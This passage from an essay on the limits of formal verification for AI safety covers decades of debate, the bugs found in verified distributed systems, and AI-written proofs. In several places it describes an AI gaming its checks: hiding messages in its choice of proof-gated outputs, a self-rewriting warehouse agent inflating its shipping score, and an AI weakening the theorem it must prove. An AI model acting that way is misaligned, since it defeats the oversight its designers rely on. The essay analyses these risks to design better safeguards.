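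2. This warehouse fits description D.

A computer can completely check a proof of the first premise, but only observation can support the second, which is a claim about floors, cables and people. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for almost fifty years about how much this limits verification.

### An old objection

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, taught it and built on it. Nobody does this for proofs about programs, they argued, because those proofs are so long and dull. They added that what people want from a program starts as an informal idea, so turning that idea into a specification must be informal too.

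In reply to the 1979 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said that an election doesn't decide whether a theorem is correct. Omohundro blames the paper for setting computer science back by decades. Proof checkers have since addressed much of the complaint about unread proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a checker rejects an invalid proof even if an AI hallucinated it. But a checker can't check whether a specification matches what someone has in mind.

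Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that a program acts on the world through a model, and that every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification that uses the same model. In Smith's example, from October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. A proof that the software met its specification wouldn't have revealed the fault if nobody had thought to include the moon in the specification.

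In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that proof applies to programs for abstract machines, but only experiment can establish what a physical chip will do. Critics objected that nobody in the field claimed to prove anything about physical chips. The logician Jon Barwise compared verification to applied mathematics, where a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits it.

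Fetzer's logic is right, but it also applies to every calculation about a bridge. Engineers rely on those calculations because long experience supports their assumptions about steel and wind. An agent that rewrites itself is a harder case because, unlike a bridge, it searches for good actions and may settle on one whose danger the model leaves out.

### Dickson's case against physical guarantees

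*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) applies the objection to the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues and to a similar proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark. Dickson argues from five premises that strong proofs about AI in the physical world are not coming soon. The table pairs each premise with a reply from Omohundro or other defenders of these proposals.

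| Dickson's premise | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs apply to symbols, not physical things | Verified software on a Mars lander still needs working transistors | Engineering models rest on known physics and can allow for uncertainty |
| The worst dangers are too complex to model | Whether a new virus would harm people | Design machines so that simpler properties are enough |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | A map of a millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes | A limit doesn't require exact measurements |
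| AI will help too late | AI can prove theorems but can't write a full model of human biology | AI is already making formal models cheaper |
| Buyers can't confirm that a proof describes their machine | A DNA synthesiser with a hidden backdoor | Build hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys |

NASA engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021. The tool addressed faults in the code, but a short circuit could still have destroyed the lander. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of past missions failed, so on that estimate perfect software would have reduced the failure rate to about 40 percent.

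Omohundro replies that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity describe everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers' models of fluids, materials and circuits are grounded in them. Others in the discussion doubt how firm that grounding is. Engineers use different approximations for different problems, fit them to measurements, and add a large margin for whatever they missed. But a perfect theory of physics still wouldn't make the warehouse a closed world. It would describe how things behave but not which things are present, so it couldn't rule out a port strike.

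Another argument in the same debate uses Gödel's completeness theorem to conclude that every system that is actually safe has a proof of its safety. The theorem guarantees a proof only if the property holds in every possible world that satisfies the axioms. Suppose the warehouse is safe because its floor happens to stay dry. If the axioms also allow a wet floor on which robots collide, no proof of safety exists.

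Defenders of formal verification can give a better answer by using models with weaker assumptions. As in worst-case planning, a proof that covers every value within a limit also covers the real one, so a guarantee requires neither an exact model nor complete data.

But someone still has to justify the limits. The defenders' own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers modeled the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has certified how far the springs can depart from real rubber.

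The two sides of the dispute over DNA are discussing different theorems. Dickson considers a proof that a given sequence is harmless, which would seem to require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Omohundro instead proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and that designers prove only that the synthesiser can't make anything else. Other defenders suggest checking whether any protein a virus codes for could help it enter a human cell. That test would block some useful gene therapies, and it doesn't cover Dickson's other example, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the DNA directly into a cell.

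Dickson's premise about complexity therefore holds for proofs that something is harmless, but not for proofs that a machine stays within a list. The list still depends on the board's judgement. Likewise, in pure software, a programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. Proving that it never triggers an undiscovered fault in someone else's database is much harder, because the proof must describe every system the program might contact.

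Dickson is also right that a proof doesn't show whether a particular machine is the one it describes. An owner can compare the running software with the verified version bit by bit, though this doesn't check the chip. Someone who uses a program over the internet can't make that comparison.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but considers it oversold for AI. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests software on random inputs, first notes that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers makes the mathematics easier, but the result then applies to a different system from the one that runs.

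Omohundro concedes this for the networks behind current AI and relies instead on a gate that checks a proof for each output. The AI can still choose among all the outputs that meet the specification, and could use that choice to send hidden messages or to pick the cracked pallets in the earlier example. Defenders suggest also requiring a proof that no other answer meets the specification, so the AI could only give that answer or decline. But most warehouse problems have many acceptable answers, so the designers would have to add arbitrary rules for choosing between them. Defenders also suggest a weaker alternative, which is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

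Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that a world model moves the problem without solving it. The designers still have to show that the model matches reality, and might do better to ask directly what could go wrong. Defenders reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, and that they at least write theirs down for others to inspect. This is an advantage when the assumptions are easier to check than the conclusion. For example, "no robot can exceed 2 metres per second" is easier to check than "no robot will injure anyone". The advantage nearly disappears if the proof assumes that the model lists every cause of injury.

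Defenders also accept that their method doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. They recommend it for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds later complained that advocates discuss feasibility with these well-understood settings in mind, but argue for the method's importance from the dangers of advanced AI in general. That complaint applies to successors. The method may suit a successor that only routes robots, but one that also negotiates with suppliers faces the kind of problem that defenders exclude, because its results depend on what particular people do.

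### Where verified systems failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that let several computers work together over a network. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results, and some invalidated the verified guarantees.

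None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs there, according to a passage that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The bugs were in three places where verified code depended on something unverified:

- **The specification** can promise too little or too much. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, mentions the question of whether a server carries out a repeated request at most once. If a warehouse's specification leaves this out, a customer who clicks twice may get two sofas without violating any theorem.
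- **The shim layer** is unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system, for example to send data over the network. The proof assumes that this code and the operating system behave as described.
- **Auxiliary tools** include the software that runs the verification. If they go wrong, the developers may not have the proof they think they have.

Three systems are too few to give a general failure rate, and counting their bugs doesn't show how many more they would have had without proofs. Still, the pattern supports both sides of the old argument, since the proofs seem to have kept bugs out of the protocols they covered, while the failures came from assumptions that nobody had proved.

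### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, writing proofs took too much work for most software to be formally verified. The best-known exception is seL4, the core of an operating system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the seL4 proof as showing that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of code.

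Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The company's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the verification company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks.

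The theorems came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each theorem states that a program built from such a test exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

This property is much weaker than the one for seL4, since a library still satisfies it if it returns a wrong answer and then exits normally. The theorems also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are different processor families.

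Leip's team proved a result for a complete run of an x86 program, but the proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that the operating system does not refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the process. The last condition resembles Everitt and colleagues' assumption that no outsider edits the agent's code.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind took on a more demanding specification, using AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A person who trusts the proof checker can skip the proofs and read only the 26,000 lines. This makes it more practical to do the careful reading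 that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted, though someone still has to do it.

AI can help write those lines too, but mistakes in them are harder to catch. In a test described by Tolmach and Klaus, Claude was asked to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and returned essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored almost 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

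A specification can also make a theorem true for the wrong reason. In one example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable. A checker accepts the proof because the logic is valid.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and naming the verified properties instead. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of such software a thousandfold. Experts used to examine important specifications, and still missed some bugs, but they can't keep up with this increase.

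Testing can provide some of the missing evidence. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. According to OpenNET, the team then compared it with the standard interpreter by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. This is good evidence of a match for programs like those in the sample, but it is statistical evidence, which formal verification was supposed to improve on.

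### Proving that a successor keeps its goal

Even if the warehouse program could get a proof of any provable theorem about its successor overnight, the designers would still have to decide what "the successor keeps its goal" means.

| Claim about the successor | Can the designers prove it? |
|---|---|
| It stores the original utility function unchanged | Yes, by comparing the two files |
| It chooses actions that serve this function according to its world model | Perhaps for a conventional planning program, but not yet for a large neural network |
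| The function's inputs still refer to the same things in the warehouse | Not by a proof about the code alone |
| Nobody outside will change the code | Only for the kinds of attack in the model |

A successor can keep the same utility function but change what its inputs track. Suppose the function counts an order as shipped when a database marks it as shipped, and the present program marks it when the parcel passes the scanner at the loading dock. The successor saves time by marking the order when it prints the label. The stored function is identical, and the successor provably maximises it, but parcels can now pile up in the building while the score rises. To rule this out, the specification has to mention the dock scanner, and someone has to check that the scanner works.

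The theorem could also be vacuously true, like the one about 3ˣ. Suppose the designers ask for a proof that whenever the successor's forecasts exactly match the present program's, the successor chooses an equally good action by the original goal. If the successor uses a better world model, the forecasts may never match exactly, in which case the theorem is true of every successor with that model, including one that ships nothing. To guard against this, the designers can require an example in which the condition holds. They can also give the prover successors with deliberately altered goals. If the prover still succeeds, the specification is too weak.

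The program shouldn't write the specification unsupervised. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. The specification should therefore be kept in the layer that the program can't edit, along with the acceptance test and the record of its error budget.

Better proofs do little to reduce the risks that remain. Suppose the checker has a 0.1 percent chance of accepting a false proof, the specification has a 10 percent chance of missing something important, and an assumption about the environment has a 5 percent chance of failing within a year. The total risk is then at most 15.1 percent. A perfect checker would reduce that bound to 15 percent, while halving the chance of a bad specification would reduce it to 10.1 percent.
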